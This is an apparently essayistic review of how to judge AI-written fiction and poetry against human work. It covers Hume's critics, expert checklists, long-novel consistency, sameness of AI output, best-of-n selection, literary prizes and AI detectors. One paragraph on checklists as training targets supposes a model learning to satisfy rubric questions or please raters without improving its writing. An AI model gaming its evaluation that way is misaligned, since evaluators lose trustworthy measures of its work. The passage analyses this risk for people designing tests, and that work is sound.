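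This definition would be circular if people counted as informed only once they had learned to like Donne. Researchers can avoid this by defining "informed" without reference to which poem people prefer, for example as having read fifty poems of each kind and being able to paraphrase the two in question. Anyone can acquire this information, so discounting everyone else's enjoyment is less elitist than it may sound. A harder problem is that informed people may still disagree. Spaar loved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* in high school, while her sisters, who are now doctors, read it and detested it. If such disagreements persist however much people learn, one poem may be better than another for some readers and worse for others, with no fact about which is better overall. Marco and colleagues lean toward this view, suggesting that a universal standard of good writing may be an oversimplification.

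In "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), David Hume argued that the standard of taste is the joint verdict of good critics, who have sound sense, delicate perception, practice, experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. He illustrated delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote* about two men asked to judge a barrel of wine. Both praise it, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and an old key on a leather strap is found at the bottom.

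The standard objection to Hume is that his argument is circular, because good art is what good critics approve and good critics are the people who approve good art. The key in the barrel suggests that we can check whether someone notices what is there without first agreeing on how good the wine is. We could check readers in the same way by planting faults in a story. Practice and experience are also easy to verify. Freedom from prejudice is much harder to verify, and the charge of elitism is strongest here, because critics often share a class and an education and may mistake their own habits for good taste. Hume's answer was to trust works that have pleased people in different countries and centuries, such as Homer's, since the influence of local prejudices should fade over time. That is reasonable for Homer, but no AI poem is old enough to be judged this way. For now, the nearest substitute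 is a panel drawn from several countries and literary traditions.

The best reason for an ordinary reader to care what Hume's critics enjoy is that their choices may predict what the reader would find rewarding with more practice. Researchers could test this by teaching beginners to read poetry for a year, then checking whether their favourites had moved towards the critics' choices. The teachers would have to leave out the critics' opinions and the poems used in the test to avoid merely training the beginners to agree.

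Davis judges quality by the poems themselves. Comparing one of Whitman's poems with a ChatGPT imitation, he calls Whitman's "incomparably the better poem" and says this is close to an objective truth. He thinks researchers could devise reasonable psychological and linguistic measures that would show it to be richer, deeper, more sophisticated and more thought-provoking. He admits that this is a risky claim, and he does not propose any specific measures.

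Davis may have chosen these criteria because Whitman does well on them. Someone who valued clarity, regular metre and cheerfulness could choose criteria that favour ChatGPT. A defender of Davis could reply that researchers should fix the measures in advance, check them on pairs where almost everyone agrees, and only then apply them to disputed cases. This would prevent researchers from choosing measures to suit the result they want, but they would still rely on human agreement to validate the measures, which brings the argument closer to Hume's.

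Quality is hard to judge from measures of originality, because rarity is at best one part of it. Russell and colleagues found that human stories had rarer combinations of narrative choices than AI stories did, with an average rarity percentile of 0.71 compared with 0.49. But a story whose hero turned into a different object in every paragraph would also be rare, whether or not it was good.

Davis answers the charge of elitism well by separating how good a poem is from whether it is reasonable to enjoy it. He says preferring the cheery, shallow AI poem may be perfectly reasonable. Most people already think this way about food and films, and see no contradiction in enjoying something they would not call great.

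Hume's account is the most useful for testing AI work, even if it is not the whole truth about art. Researchers can use it to decide which judges to recruit, and they can check most of his requirements without already knowing which work is better.

### Measures that try to capture more than liking

In 1982, the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced the consensual assessment technique, a method for measuring creativity. Several experts in the field independently rate works from "not at all creative" to "very creative", using their own sense of what the word means, and their combined rating is the measure. The method's reliability varies. Bianchi and colleagues cite studies that support it and others that found personal or cultural bias in the ratings, and they note that the degree of consensus depends on who the raters are. Yang and colleagues point out that even when raters agree, the measure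 may not be valid, because they may all be responding to the same surface features.

*Art or Artifice?* combined Amabile's reliance on experts with a checklist. The researchers asked eight writers and teachers of writing how to recognize creativity in a story, received 126 suggestions and condensed them into 14 yes-or-no questions. They named the checklist the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, after a well-known test of creative thinking. Ten other experts then applied it to the unsigned New Yorker and AI stories. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers for five of the questions and the average for all 14.

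| Question | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 | New Yorker | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the parts form a satisfying whole? | 22 | 33 | 56 | 92 | 0.27 |
| Is it free of clichés? | 3 | 44 | 19 | 92 | 0.40 |
| Would an average reader get an original idea from it? | 0 | 19 | 11 | 75 | 0.66 |
| Does it have meaning below the surface? | 3 | 11 | 6 | 89 | 0.66 |
| Are the characters suitably complex? | 8 | 17 | 17 | 61 | 0.31 |
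| Average of all 14 | 9 | 28 | 30 | 85 | 0.41 |

Experts agreed only moderately on individual questions, but they agreed more on how many questions a story passed, with a correlation of 0.69. Chakrabarty and colleagues take this as support for using the whole set of questions.

That correlation is limited evidence that the test can rank good stories. The New Yorker stories passed 11.9 questions on average and the AI stories about 3.1. If scores within each group had a standard deviation of 2.5 questions, this gap would produce a correlation of about 0.70 even if experts did not agree at all on which stories within a group were better. Similarly, on the question about meaning below the surface, the gap between New Yorker and AI stories would by itself give a kappa of about 0.64, close to the actual 0.66. The test clearly separated magazine fiction from AI fiction of 2023, but these figures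 do not show that it could separate a good story from a slightly better one, which testing a current model might require.

The experts may also have recognized the AI stories without labels and scored them lower as a result. When asked at the end, they attributed more than 80 per cent of the stories by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to AI.

Researchers still use the checklist. In *NarrativeLoom* (2026), which studies a storytelling system with several AI personas, the evaluators were four professionals with 8 to 18 years of writing experience. *CreativityPrism* (2025) keeps only the questions with a kappa of at least 0.4 and has an AI model answer them. Six of the 14 questions would qualify by the original figures. An AI judge is cheap but risky. In the 2023 study, the three AI models' verdicts had almost no correlation with the experts', and *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites a 2026 finding that an AI judge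 of creative writing preferred the style typical of AI. Newer models may judge better, but researchers should check them against experts on the stories being judged.

A checklist may also be worse than asking experts to choose between two pieces of work. Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 produce legal documents at three intended levels of quality, then had practising lawyers compare them in pairs and score them on detailed checklists. The paired choices recovered the intended order far better than the checklist scores did (average rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.15) and took less than half the time. Legal documents differ from stories, and the checklists were specific to each task, but the result suggests that the paired format is not what is wrong with preference tests, and that who chooses and what they know may matter more.

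The method would transfer well to fiction. Researchers could take an admired story, make one copy with a weaker ending and another with both a weaker ending and flat dialogue, and see which measures rank the three versions correctly. A measure that failed this test would be no use for comparing AI with human work.

Checklists can also become training targets. Yang and colleagues describe checklists and paired preferences as the two main training signals in fields where no one can easily verify an answer, and *Rubric Curriculum RL* applies checklists to creative writing. A model trained on questions about subtext and clichés may learn to satisfy the questions without writing better stories, just as a model trained on preferences may learn to please raters. Testers should therefore keep some questions secret.

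Asking people to rate a work again after a second reading could reveal qualities that a checklist misses. Bianchi and colleagues discuss a psychological model that divides liking into two stages. The first is immediate pleasure, which depends on how easily a person takes in the work. The second is interest, which can follow if the person makes an effort and comes to understand the work better. Readers might therefore prefer an easy poem to a difficult one at first but change their minds later. Bianchi and colleagues know of only one study that has used this model to examine responses to AI art, and it asked extra questions about meaning and profundity instead of having people return to the work later. Porter and Machery, Appel and colleagues, and Chakrabarty and colleagues did not ask for delayed ratings either, so their results don't show whether AI work holds up as well as human work when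 people return to it.

A simple delayed test would have readers rate a set of AI and human poems, write down a week later what they remembered of each, then reread and rate them again. Subtracting the change in the human poems' average rating from the change in the AI poems' would show how much the gap between them had moved. In Porter and Machery's blind group, the AI poems led by 1.12 points on a 7-point scale. If they lost 0.4 points on a second reading and the human poems gained 0.4, the lead would shrink to about 0.3.

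Researchers should ask some readers to rate the poems a second time without rereading them, to measure how much scores drift regardless of rereading. They should also pay readers enough to come back, because otherwise the second ratings would come mainly from those who enjoyed the poems the first time.

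## Do tests on short, single pieces carry over to long works and whole bodies of work?

Most writing tests so far have used pieces that take a few minutes to read. Chakrabarty and colleagues limited passages to 450 words, partly because they thought a passage of that length shows the voice a writer has to sustain in any longer work. But readers can't tell from such a short passage whether they would still enjoy that voice after 300 pages.

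### What a page cannot show

Readers can't tell from a single page whether the middle of a novel drags, or whether a character who loses a child has changed two hundred pages later. A habit that works on one page can also become a fault over a whole book. Russell and colleagues found that 81 per cent of AI stories conveyed emotion mainly through bodily sensations, compared with 38 per cent of human ones. Describing fear as a tightening chest works well once, but if a novel does it in forty scenes, the reader may start to notice the repetition.

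The stories in the study averaged about 5,000 words, long enough for differences in plot to appear. Of the AI stories, 79 per cent were classed as having no subplots, compared with 57 per cent of the human ones, and the human stories jumped around more in time. A single plot told in order isn't a flaw in a short story, but it may be thin for a novel. The stories in Mark Lawrence's contest were very short, so human authors could not benefit from being able to handle a subplot.

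The difficulty of staying consistent also grows faster than the length of the work. If each chapter establishes ten facts, one chapter has 45 pairs of facts that might contradict each other, and thirty chapters have 44,850.

### Evaluations of long AI fiction

Researchers have mostly used AI models to judge long AI fiction, because people need hours to read it. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave a range of models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. They then had OpenAI's o4-mini look for contradictions, such as a lady in Victorian London taking out her iPhone. GPT-5 made 0.11 errors per 10,000 words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 0.52 and GPT-4o made 0.71. GPT-4o made no more errors per story than GPT-5, but only because its stories averaged 1,241 words. Errors of fact and chronology were the most common, and longer stories had more errors.

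Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, generated stories of up to 100,000 words, the length of a novel. Their system writes one chapter at a time from a fixed outline. After each chapter, the model updates a structured record of where each character is and what they know, what has happened, and what has been set up but not yet resolved, such as an unexplained clue. The model can also search earlier chapters. Wan and Chen compared this with a simpler method in which the model rewrites a summary of the story after every chapter. The table gives contradictions per 10,000 words.

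| Target length in words | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, record | GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 20,000 | 10.9 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 | 11.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

With the record, stories of 100,000 words had about as many contradictions per page as much shorter ones, and each novel cost about $1.32 with DeepSeek's model. So in 2026, keeping a story's facts consistent no longer seems to be what stops AI from writing at this length.

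These counts depend heavily on the judge. Li and colleagues found about 1 error per 10,000 words from a system called DOME, while Wan and Chen found 7 to 10 on the closest equivalent measure, even though they ran DOME on newer models. AI judges also miss more in longer texts. When Wan and Chen's judge read whole stories, the rate of reported errors fell by about 40 per cent between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and again between 50,000 and 100,000, without any sign that the writing had improved. They therefore had the judge look for errors only in about the last 10,000 words, checking these against everything before them.

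Neither set of figures includes a human novel, so we can't tell from them whether seven contradictions per 10,000 words is a lot. Even great novels contain contradictions that do them little harm. In the first edition of *Don Quixote*, for example, Sancho Panza's donkey disappears and comes back without explanation.

AI judges' scores for overall quality are even harder to interpret. Wan and Chen's judge gave the novels written with the record about 9.2 out of 10, but it gave stories of every length and from both methods between 8.9 and 9.3, so it hardly distinguished between them. *From Personas to Plot* (2026) used AI judges on stories of 20 and 100 pages. Its researchers checked a sample of the judgments against the text and agreed with 136 of 160 editorial comments by Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of the faults it reported were therefore real, but the check didn't measure how many it missed.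 One method in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (2025) gives the judge a plot summary, a character analysis and some excerpts instead of the whole book. A summary may be enough to judge plot, but it is a poor basis for judging pace because it leaves out the parts where nothing happens.

A blind test with human readers would be expensive but possible. A person reading 250 words a minute can finish a 100,000-word novel in under seven hours. If 20 people read each of ten AI novels and ten human ones, the total would be about 2,700 hours, or $40,000 at $15 an hour. Researchers could pay readers the same whether or not they finished and record where each one stopped. This would show how long each novel kept people reading, which a short test can't measure.

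### Winning every pair with the same story

Even a perfect test of single works can give the wrong answer about a body of work. Suppose an AI writes ten stories and a group of human writers produces ten in total. Each AI story is worth 7 points to someone who reads it on its own, and each human story is worth 6. If judges compare every AI story with every human story, the AI wins all 100 pairs.

But the ten AI stories share a plot, so after reading one, a reader gets only 3 points from each of the others. Reading all ten gives 7 + 9 × 3 = 34 points, while the ten human stories give 60. The human collection is better whenever a repeat is worth less than (60 − 7)/9, or about 5.9 points, which is about a sixth less than the 7 points for the first AI story. Judges who compare one AI story with one human story can't detect this, because none of them sees two AI stories.

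Variety matters even to people who read only one story, provided they can choose it. Suppose each human story is worth 9 points to one reader in ten and 5 to everyone else, while every AI story is worth 6 to everybody. Readers would prefer the AI story in 90 per cent of random pairings. But readers who can choose would be better off with the human stories, because each of them can find one worth 9.

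In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 continue the opening of a very short story by Franz Kafka 100 times. In the opening, a lost man asks a policeman the way to the station. Kafka's policeman tells the man to give it up and turns away. None of GPT-4's policemen did anything like this. In 50 of the continuations the policeman said to take the second left, in 18 he said to take the second right, and 16 mentioned a bakery. Someone who compared a single continuation with Kafka's ending would have no reason to suspect this repetition, and someone who read two at random would find the second left in both only about a quarter of the time.

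### Better stories that are more alike

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, found a milder form of the same problem in stories by people who took ideas from AI. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, another could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing that some writers had been offered AI ideas.

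Stories by the group with up to five AI ideas scored 8.1 per cent higher for novelty and 9 per cent higher for usefulness, which included how suitable and publishable a story seemed. Writers who scored lowest on a word-association test of creativity gained the most, and those who scored highest gained almost nothing. But the stories within each group that had access to AI were more alike. Doshi and Hauser call this a social dilemma, because each writer does better by using AI while the stories as a whole become less varied.

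The loss of variety was small. On a similarity scale from 0 to 100, access to one AI idea added 0.87 points and access to five added 0.72. Doshi and Hauser describe this as 9 to 11 per cent of the range among stories written without AI, but that range was only 8.1 points. The group with five ideas also had larger gains in ratings than the group with one, with no clear extra loss of variety, so higher ratings do not have to come with less variety. Still, the result is a problem for measuring originality by asking readers about one story at a time, because readers rated the AI-assisted stories as more novel even though those stories were more alike.

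### How alike are AI outputs?

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the best-known study of sameness in AI output, Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. They compared the answers using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Two embeddings have a cosine similarity of 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated. A model's 50 answers to the same request usually had an average similarity above 0.8, and answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company independently produced an identical motto for a self-help page, and most models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

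Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that a similarity of 0.8 means less than it seems to. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity between answers to different requests, which is only about 0.1. But two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically score about 0.7, and that 20 to 32 per cent of such pairs exceed 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' study, at least 61 per cent of pairs did. So part of the effect remains, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question.

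Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that the original study has no human comparison. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a hundred people might well do the same. The team tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that most of them came from AI.

D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared AI stories with human ones and found that different models tell similar stories. They took 44 prompts and human stories of 200 to 300 words from a Reddit writing forum and gave the same prompts to ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Judges then read three stories from one prompt and chose which of two had a narrative closer to the third. When the third story was by one model and the other two were by a human and a different model, people picked the different model's story 91 per cent of the time.

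More surprisingly, when the third story was human, people picked the AI story over another human story 73 per cent of the time. This rests on only 11 sets of stories, but an automated comparison of the full collection gave a similar figure, 69 per cent. D K and Hatzel suggest that leading models write something close to an average human story, which would explain the result. If human stories scatter around a centre, the average squared distance between two of them is twice the average squared distance from one of them to the centre. A story at the centre is therefore, on average, more like a human story than another human story is. Such a story could easily pass as human and please many readers, but a hundred of them would be nearly interchangeable.

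In another experiment, the models were given all the earlier AI stories for a prompt and told to write something as different as possible. The new stories were still much more like one another than like human ones.

Wilkens (2026) had more success in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*. He had GPT-5 write 1,400 opening chapters of novels meant to win prizes, giving it a short biography of an imaginary author each time. The chapters' average similarity to one another was 0.58, lower than the 0.64 for 258 real novels that had won or been shortlisted for major prizes. When he instead gave it only a one-line request for the first chapter of a novel, similarity rose to 0.68.

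The comparison with real novels favours the AI because Wilkens represented each human novel by an average over the whole book. Averaging smooths out whatever makes one chapter unusual, so whole books look more alike than single chapters do. Comparing the AI chapters with human opening chapters would fix this. The comparison between the two kinds of prompt does not have this problem, and it shows that much of the sameness comes from repeating the same bare prompt.

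But the variety came partly from Wilkens, who based the biographies on real novelists. Chapters written from the same biography had a similarity of 0.71. Giving GPT-5 an invented author from Portsmouth with a military childhood may also change the setting and subject, which affect the embeddings, without changing the kind of plot. This could explain why Wilkens succeeded and D K and Hatzel, who compared narratives, did not. Schaeffer and colleagues found something similar with metaphors. When they asked models to write as a poet known for startling images, the embeddings became much more varied, but the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance.

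### Originality compared with what?

Originality depends on what already exists, so measuring it requires comparing a work with a set of other works, and the choice of set can decide the result. In Schaeffer and colleagues' collection, 604 of 750 AI answers compared time to a river. That comparison was original only when someone first made it, even though the 604th answer to use it could be as well written as the first.

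Some researchers measure novelty by counting word sequences that do not appear in existing text. D K and Hatzel cite one such study in which professional authors scored 66.2 per cent higher than language models, and another in which later training raised models' scores above the average human's. They also cite work showing that these counts do not match experts' judgments. This is unsurprising, since a typing error also creates a new word sequence, and an old plot can be told entirely in new sequences.

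Xu and colleagues measure plot instead. They cut a story off at several points before the event of interest, have a model write many continuations from each, and count how often a similar event appears. For event i, the score is

score = −Σ λʲ log pⱼ / Σ λʲ,

where pⱼ is the share of continuations from cut j that contain the event, and λ is a number below 1 that gives more weight to earlier cuts. An event in half of the continuations scores 0.69 at that cut, and one in a hundredth of them scores 4.6. (Events that never recur need a stand-in value, because the logarithm of zero is infinite.) Across 100 stories, human plots rarely recurred in the AI continuations, and the scores agreed moderately with how surprising people found each part of a story.

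This method only measures whether a language model would have thought of the event, so a human writer who copied an obscure novel could score very well. It also favours human stories, because it compares AI stories with continuations by similar models but does not compare human stories with continuations by other people. Collecting human continuations would correct this.

Russell and colleagues' measure of rarity has a related problem. They described each story by 304 features, such as how much the plot jumps around in time, and measured its distance from the 25 most similar stories in the collection. The human story was the rarest of the six written to the same prompt 57.8 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent by chance. But five-sixths of the collection was AI work, so an AI story had far more AI stories it could resemble than a human story had human ones. The spread within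 each source is a fairer measure. On average, human stories were 22 per cent further from the centre of the human group than AI stories were from the centre of their own model's group.

Even this compares one model with many human authors. One author's collected stories also share themes, settings and favourite words, so we wouldn't expect them to be as varied as stories by many authors. Whether to expect that variety from one model depends on the claim. If the claim is that a model writes better than a particular author, its hundred stories should be compared with a hundred by that author. If the claim is that AI could replace human fiction, the model's stories should be compared with those of all the human authors, because many millions of people use the same few models.

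### Picking the best attempt

Having people pick the best of many AI attempts can change the result of a test. In the GPT-2 experiments by Köbis and Mossink (2021), readers compared human poems with AI poems that were either chosen at random or picked by people as the best. Readers could recognize the random AI poems but not the picked ones. (In their literature review, Asano and Bastos instead report that readers could not recognize the random poems.) Hitsuwari and colleagues (2023) found that AI haiku selected by people got the highest ratings for beauty, while unselected ones scored about the same as human haiku.

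The effect of selection can be very large. Suppose that AI and human attempts are equally good on average and equally varied, and that an editor can always identify the best. If the editor picks the best of n AI attempts and the best of m human ones, the AI's choice wins with probability

n / (n + m),

because the best of all the attempts is equally likely to be any of them. With one attempt each, the AI wins half the time. The best of 50 AI attempts beats a single human attempt 98 per cent of the time, although the AI is no better at writing. Real editors make mistakes, so the actual advantage would be smaller. But some people who enter prizes with AI work do choose from dozens of attempts.

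Published human work has the same advantage, since authors and editors have already discarded the weaker attempts. Russell and colleagues compared published anthology stories with one attempt by each model, and D K and Hatzel used only human stories with at least 100 reader votes. If unselected AI output loses to such work, that is weak evidence that the model cannot write as well.

Selection also helps varied writers more than consistent ones. The best of 50 attempts is typically about 2.25 standard deviations above the average. Choosing the best of 50 stories therefore gains about 3.4 points if the standard deviation in quality is 1.5 points, but only 1.1 if it is 0.5. If a model's stories are as alike in quality as they are in plot, choosing the best of 50 will gain little, and a test of single unselected pieces will miss one of the main strengths of human writing.

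A fair rule would give both sides the same opportunity to choose their best work. For newly commissioned work, each writer could make as many drafts as the deadline allows and submit one, while the AI system could make as many as a fixed budget allows and software would choose one to submit. If a person chooses for the AI, the human writers should have an editor too. To compare AI with published work, an editor could read 1,000 unsigned human submissions and 1,000 AI ones, mixed together, and the test would use the ten best from each source.

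For a body of work, judges should read the ten chosen pieces as a set. If an editor scores each AI story separately and keeps the top ten, all ten could easily be versions of the same story.

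## What do prizes, sales and streams show?

Prizes and markets test AI work outside the laboratory. Entrants to a literary prize choose their own best attempt, judges often don't know who wrote each entry, and readers and listeners spend their own money and time. But a win for AI is weak evidence unless we know how much of the work the AI made, whether the judges knew AI was involved, and how many other AI entries lost.

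### Three winners out of four

The Japanese newspaper company Nikkei runs an annual prize for short science fiction, named after the writer Shinichi Hoshi, that accepts entries made by or with AI. According to its press release, *日経「星新一賞」グランプリに しゃみずい 氏* (2026), the organizers counted 491 of the round's 2,107 entries as partly AI-made, up from 93 of 1,657 the year before. Three of the four winners in the general division, including the grand prize winner, had used AI at some point.

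On these figures, AI-assisted stories were 23 per cent of the entries and 75 per cent of the general division's winners. These shares are not quite comparable, because the 2,107 entries include a junior division with its own winners. In the next round, 88 per cent of entries were in the general division. If the split was similar in this round, and all 491 AI-assisted stories were in the general division, they made up about 27 per cent of it. Four winners picked at random would then include at least three AI-assisted stories about 6 per cent of the time. That is suggestive, but four winners are too few to show much.

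A bigger problem is that "partly AI-made" covers very different uses of AI. Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature*, a list of such cases, reports that the grand prize winner, Shamizui, apparently used AI only to name a fictional disease. Rino Takinouchi got initial material from ChatGPT, then corrected its confused pronouns and broken logic, changed the ending and added material about gene editing. En Shijima said that working with AI felt more like choosing than writing. All three stories count equally in Nikkei's figures, though naming a disease is too small a contribution to credit AI with the grand prize.

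If Shamizui's story counts as human work, AI-assisted stories won two of the four prizes. If the winners were drawn at random, AI-assisted stories would win at least two prizes about 29 per cent of the time. But other entrants may have used AI as lightly as Shamizui did, and their stories would then have to count as human work too. That would leave fewer AI-assisted entries, so two wins would be less likely by chance. We can't tell how much less likely without knowing how each of the 491 entrants used AI.

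The figures also can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the people who used it. If experienced writers were more likely to try AI, AI-assisted stories would win more often even if AI didn't help. Doshi and Hauser avoided this problem by choosing at random who could ask for AI ideas, which isn't possible with a prize.

Nearly all the entries lost, with or without AI assistance. The losing entries matter too, as an earlier Hoshi result shows. Kamome Ashizawa made 101 stories with AI in three weeks, and one of them won an excellence award in 2022, the first for an AI-assisted story. According to Yu, Ashizawa wrote most of the winning story, while the other hundred were mostly machine-generated.

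The Nikkei Hoshi Shinichi Literary Award's rules for the 2026 round allowed one entry per person, so nobody could win by submitting hundreds. Judges did not see entrants' personal details, but this does not by itself hide the use of AI. The last results are due in February 2027. The organizers announced in *日経「星新一賞」今期で終了のお知らせ* (2026) that the award will then end because it has largely achieved its founding purpose. They did not mention AI as a reason, though entries had risen again, to 2,725.

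### When the judges did not know

In 2023 the story "The Land of Machine Memories" won second prize in a science fiction contest in Jiangsu, China. China Daily's *Possible indicator of things to come* (2024) reports that AI made the title, text, illustrations and pen name, and that only one of the six judges realized a machine had written it. Shen Yang, a professor at Tsinghua University, produced it in three hours with 66 prompts, according to AI Business' *Author Admits to Using AI to Write Award-winning Novel*. An organizer later confirmed to the Yangtse Evening Post (2026) that the association behind the contest had invited Shen to enter.

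This comes closer to a blind test than the Hoshi award does, since the AI did nearly all the work and most of the judges did not know that. But the prize was easy to win. Yu reports that 90 of roughly 200 entries received awards and that 18 stories shared second prize, so a story picked at random would have had about a 45 per cent chance of winning something and a 9 per cent chance of winning second prize. The result suggests that the story was competent, but not that it was better than most of the human entries that won nothing, let alone the best entries.

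The same association ran a new contest in 2026 with a separate track for AI-assisted science fiction, so these stories did not have to beat human ones. It awarded 667 prizes among 1,451 entries, and 53 of those prizes went to the AI track, which had just over a hundred valid entries. Entrants had to report how they had used AI, and judges rejected hollow, formulaic stories that seemed wholly AI-generated. The first-prize winner had worked out the idea, plot, characters and emotions alone, then used AI to sort through ideas for the setting and check the story's logic.

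The AlphaPolis case of 2025 is better evidence for AI. AlphaPolis, a Japanese publisher of light novels and manga, gave a web novel both the Grand Prize and the Reader's Choice award in its fantasy contest. Automaton's *AI-generated isekai novel that won a literary contest Grand Prize* reports that the novel turned out to be predominantly AI-generated, and that AlphaPolis changed its rules to ban such works and then cancelled the planned book and manga. According to Yu, the author said that AI had made a large majority of the novel.

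So AI wrote most of a long work that won over both a publisher and its readers, which none of the short blind tests could have shown. But it beat other web novels in one popular genre, not the best fantasy fiction. Readers of serials may reward frequent new chapters, which AI makes much easier to produce. We also don't know how many other AI novels entered and lost.

Some juries may reward the use of AI itself. In 2021 a collection by "Liza Gennart" won Slovakia's annual prize for the best original book of Slovak poetry. Zuzana Husárová and Ľubomír Panák had trained GPT-2 on 2,108 Slovak works, then selected and lightly edited its poems. GPT-2's poems lost to human ones in Köbis and Mossink's blind test, so the model probably didn't write better poetry than Slovakia's best poets. The jury more likely admired the project, or Husárová and Panák's taste in choosing the poems.

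### Half a sentence in a Goncourt winner

Famous prizes have gone to novels that contain very little AI text. Rie Kudan won Japan's Akutagawa Prize in 2024 for *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*. She had consulted ChatGPT for the replies of an AI in the novel, and said after winning that about 5 per cent of the book came from generative AI. Yu reports that she later reduced the estimate to about one page out of 143, or 0.7 per cent. Her estimate fell by a factor of seven, so other authors' percentages are probably rough guesses too.

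Philippe Jaenada won the Goncourt, France's best-known literary prize, on 3 November 2026 for his novel *L'Inconnue du quai de Javel*. The next day he said on the radio that he had used AI in three ways, according to Blick's *Philippe Jaenada assume avoir utilisé l'IA pour «L'Inconnue du quai de Javel»* (2026). He had included one sentence by ChatGPT to play with the reader, made fun of its absurd answers to a technical question, and used it for technical research. At first he told only the jury which sentence it was, but within days he revealed it on air. RTL's *Si tu veux je t'invente un cliché* (2026) calls it the book's only half-sentence by AI.

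The Euronews headline *Goncourt 2026 winner Philippe Jaenada admits using AI in novel* (2026) is accurate, but someone who read only that might imagine something much closer to the AlphaPolis novel.

| Prize | What AI reportedly did | Did the judges know? | AI entries that lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoshi award, 2026 | Ranged from naming a disease to drafting text | Unclear | Nearly all of 491 |
| Jiangsu contest, 2023 | Title, text, pictures and pen name | No, but one of six realized | Unknown |
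| AlphaPolis, 2025 | A large majority of a web novel | Apparently not | Unknown |
| Akutagawa Prize, 2024 | About one page of 143 | Unclear | Unknown |
| Goncourt, 2026 | Half a sentence | Told on the day of the award | Unknown |

AI did most of the writing in the works that won prizes in a generous regional contest and a web-novel award, but almost none in the works that won the two most prestigious prizes.

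### The Caine Prize review

In October 2026 the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing for the short story "The Blue Fighter". Days later Vauhini Vara suggested in The Atlantic that AI had written it. The AI detector Pangram had flagged almost the whole story, according to NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026). Kundizeza denied using AI.

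After a month-long investigation, the prize announced on 11 November that the award stands. According to the Caine Prize's *Press* page, the review included interviews with Kundizeza, the judges and the magazine that first published the story. An independent digital forensics investigator examined the metadata of Kundizeza's drafts (information stored with a file, such as when it was created or saved). Four Word documents from before the final submission represented up to 27 hours of writing and editing. The author and publisher also supplied documents showing how the story had developed between April and June 2025. The review found no evidence that generative AI had produced the story.

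According to allAfrica's *Author Simbarashe Kundizeza Cleared of AI Allegations* (2026), Kundizeza told the BBC that the story began with a poem by the South African writer Vangile Gantsho about her father's obsession with building fish tanks, and that he added fictionalized details from his own life. The prize's review also mentions considerable communication with the poet who inspired the piece.

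"The Blue Fighter" should therefore not count as an AI victory. The prize organizers had evidence about how Kundizeza wrote the story, whereas a detector analyzes only the finished text.

### What a detector can establish

An AI detector learns from examples of human and AI text, then estimates which kind a new text resembles. How much a flag proves depends on the detector's mistakes and on how common AI work is among the texts it checks:

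odds after a flag = odds before × (share of AI texts flagged / share of human texts flagged).

Suppose AI wrote one in twenty prize-winning stories, and a detector flags 95 per cent of AI stories and 1 per cent of human ones. The odds that AI wrote a flagged story are 1/19 × 95, or 5 to 1, so one in six accused writers is innocent. If the detector flags only 0.1 per cent of human stories, the odds are 50 to 1. Even then, checking many thousands of stories would produce some false accusations.

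The Atlantic told NPR that Pangram had rated all 25 previous Caine winners as fully human. Most of those stories are older than ChatGPT, which makes this a useful check. But a detector that wrongly flagged one human story in ten would still clear all 25 about 7 per cent of the time, so the result does not show that false alarms are rare. A 2023 Stanford study found that many detectors consistently misclassified English writing by non-native speakers, but most studies of Pangram, which came later, have found no such errors, NPR reports. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, still warns against accusing anyone based on a detector's result alone.

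Checking one group of writers more often than others also produces more false accusations against that group, even if the detector makes equally few mistakes with every group. NPR notes that all the writers accused in this year's prize scandals were non-white, and Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, calls this racism.

Detectors also miss AI work. In an experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, Pangram flagged only one of 30 passages written by fine-tuned models, so a clean result does not prove that a person wrote a story. Human judges can't be relied on to catch what detectors miss. Ran Satomi, a novelist who judges a Japanese literary prize, wrote in *小説部門：講評* (2025) that judges cannot catch every form of cheating and that he assumes entrants act in good faith.

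Drafts and metadata also have limits. Metadata can support an author's account or cast doubt on it, but it rarely shows who composed each sentence. In September 2026 the Goncourt's organizers dropped a novel by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien from their longlist after accusations of AI use. Orélien denied that a machine had written any sentence. According to Yu, his Canadian publisher cut ties with him after an outside review reportedly found signs of AI in the metadata of his working documents, but the publisher said it still did not know how much AI he had used.

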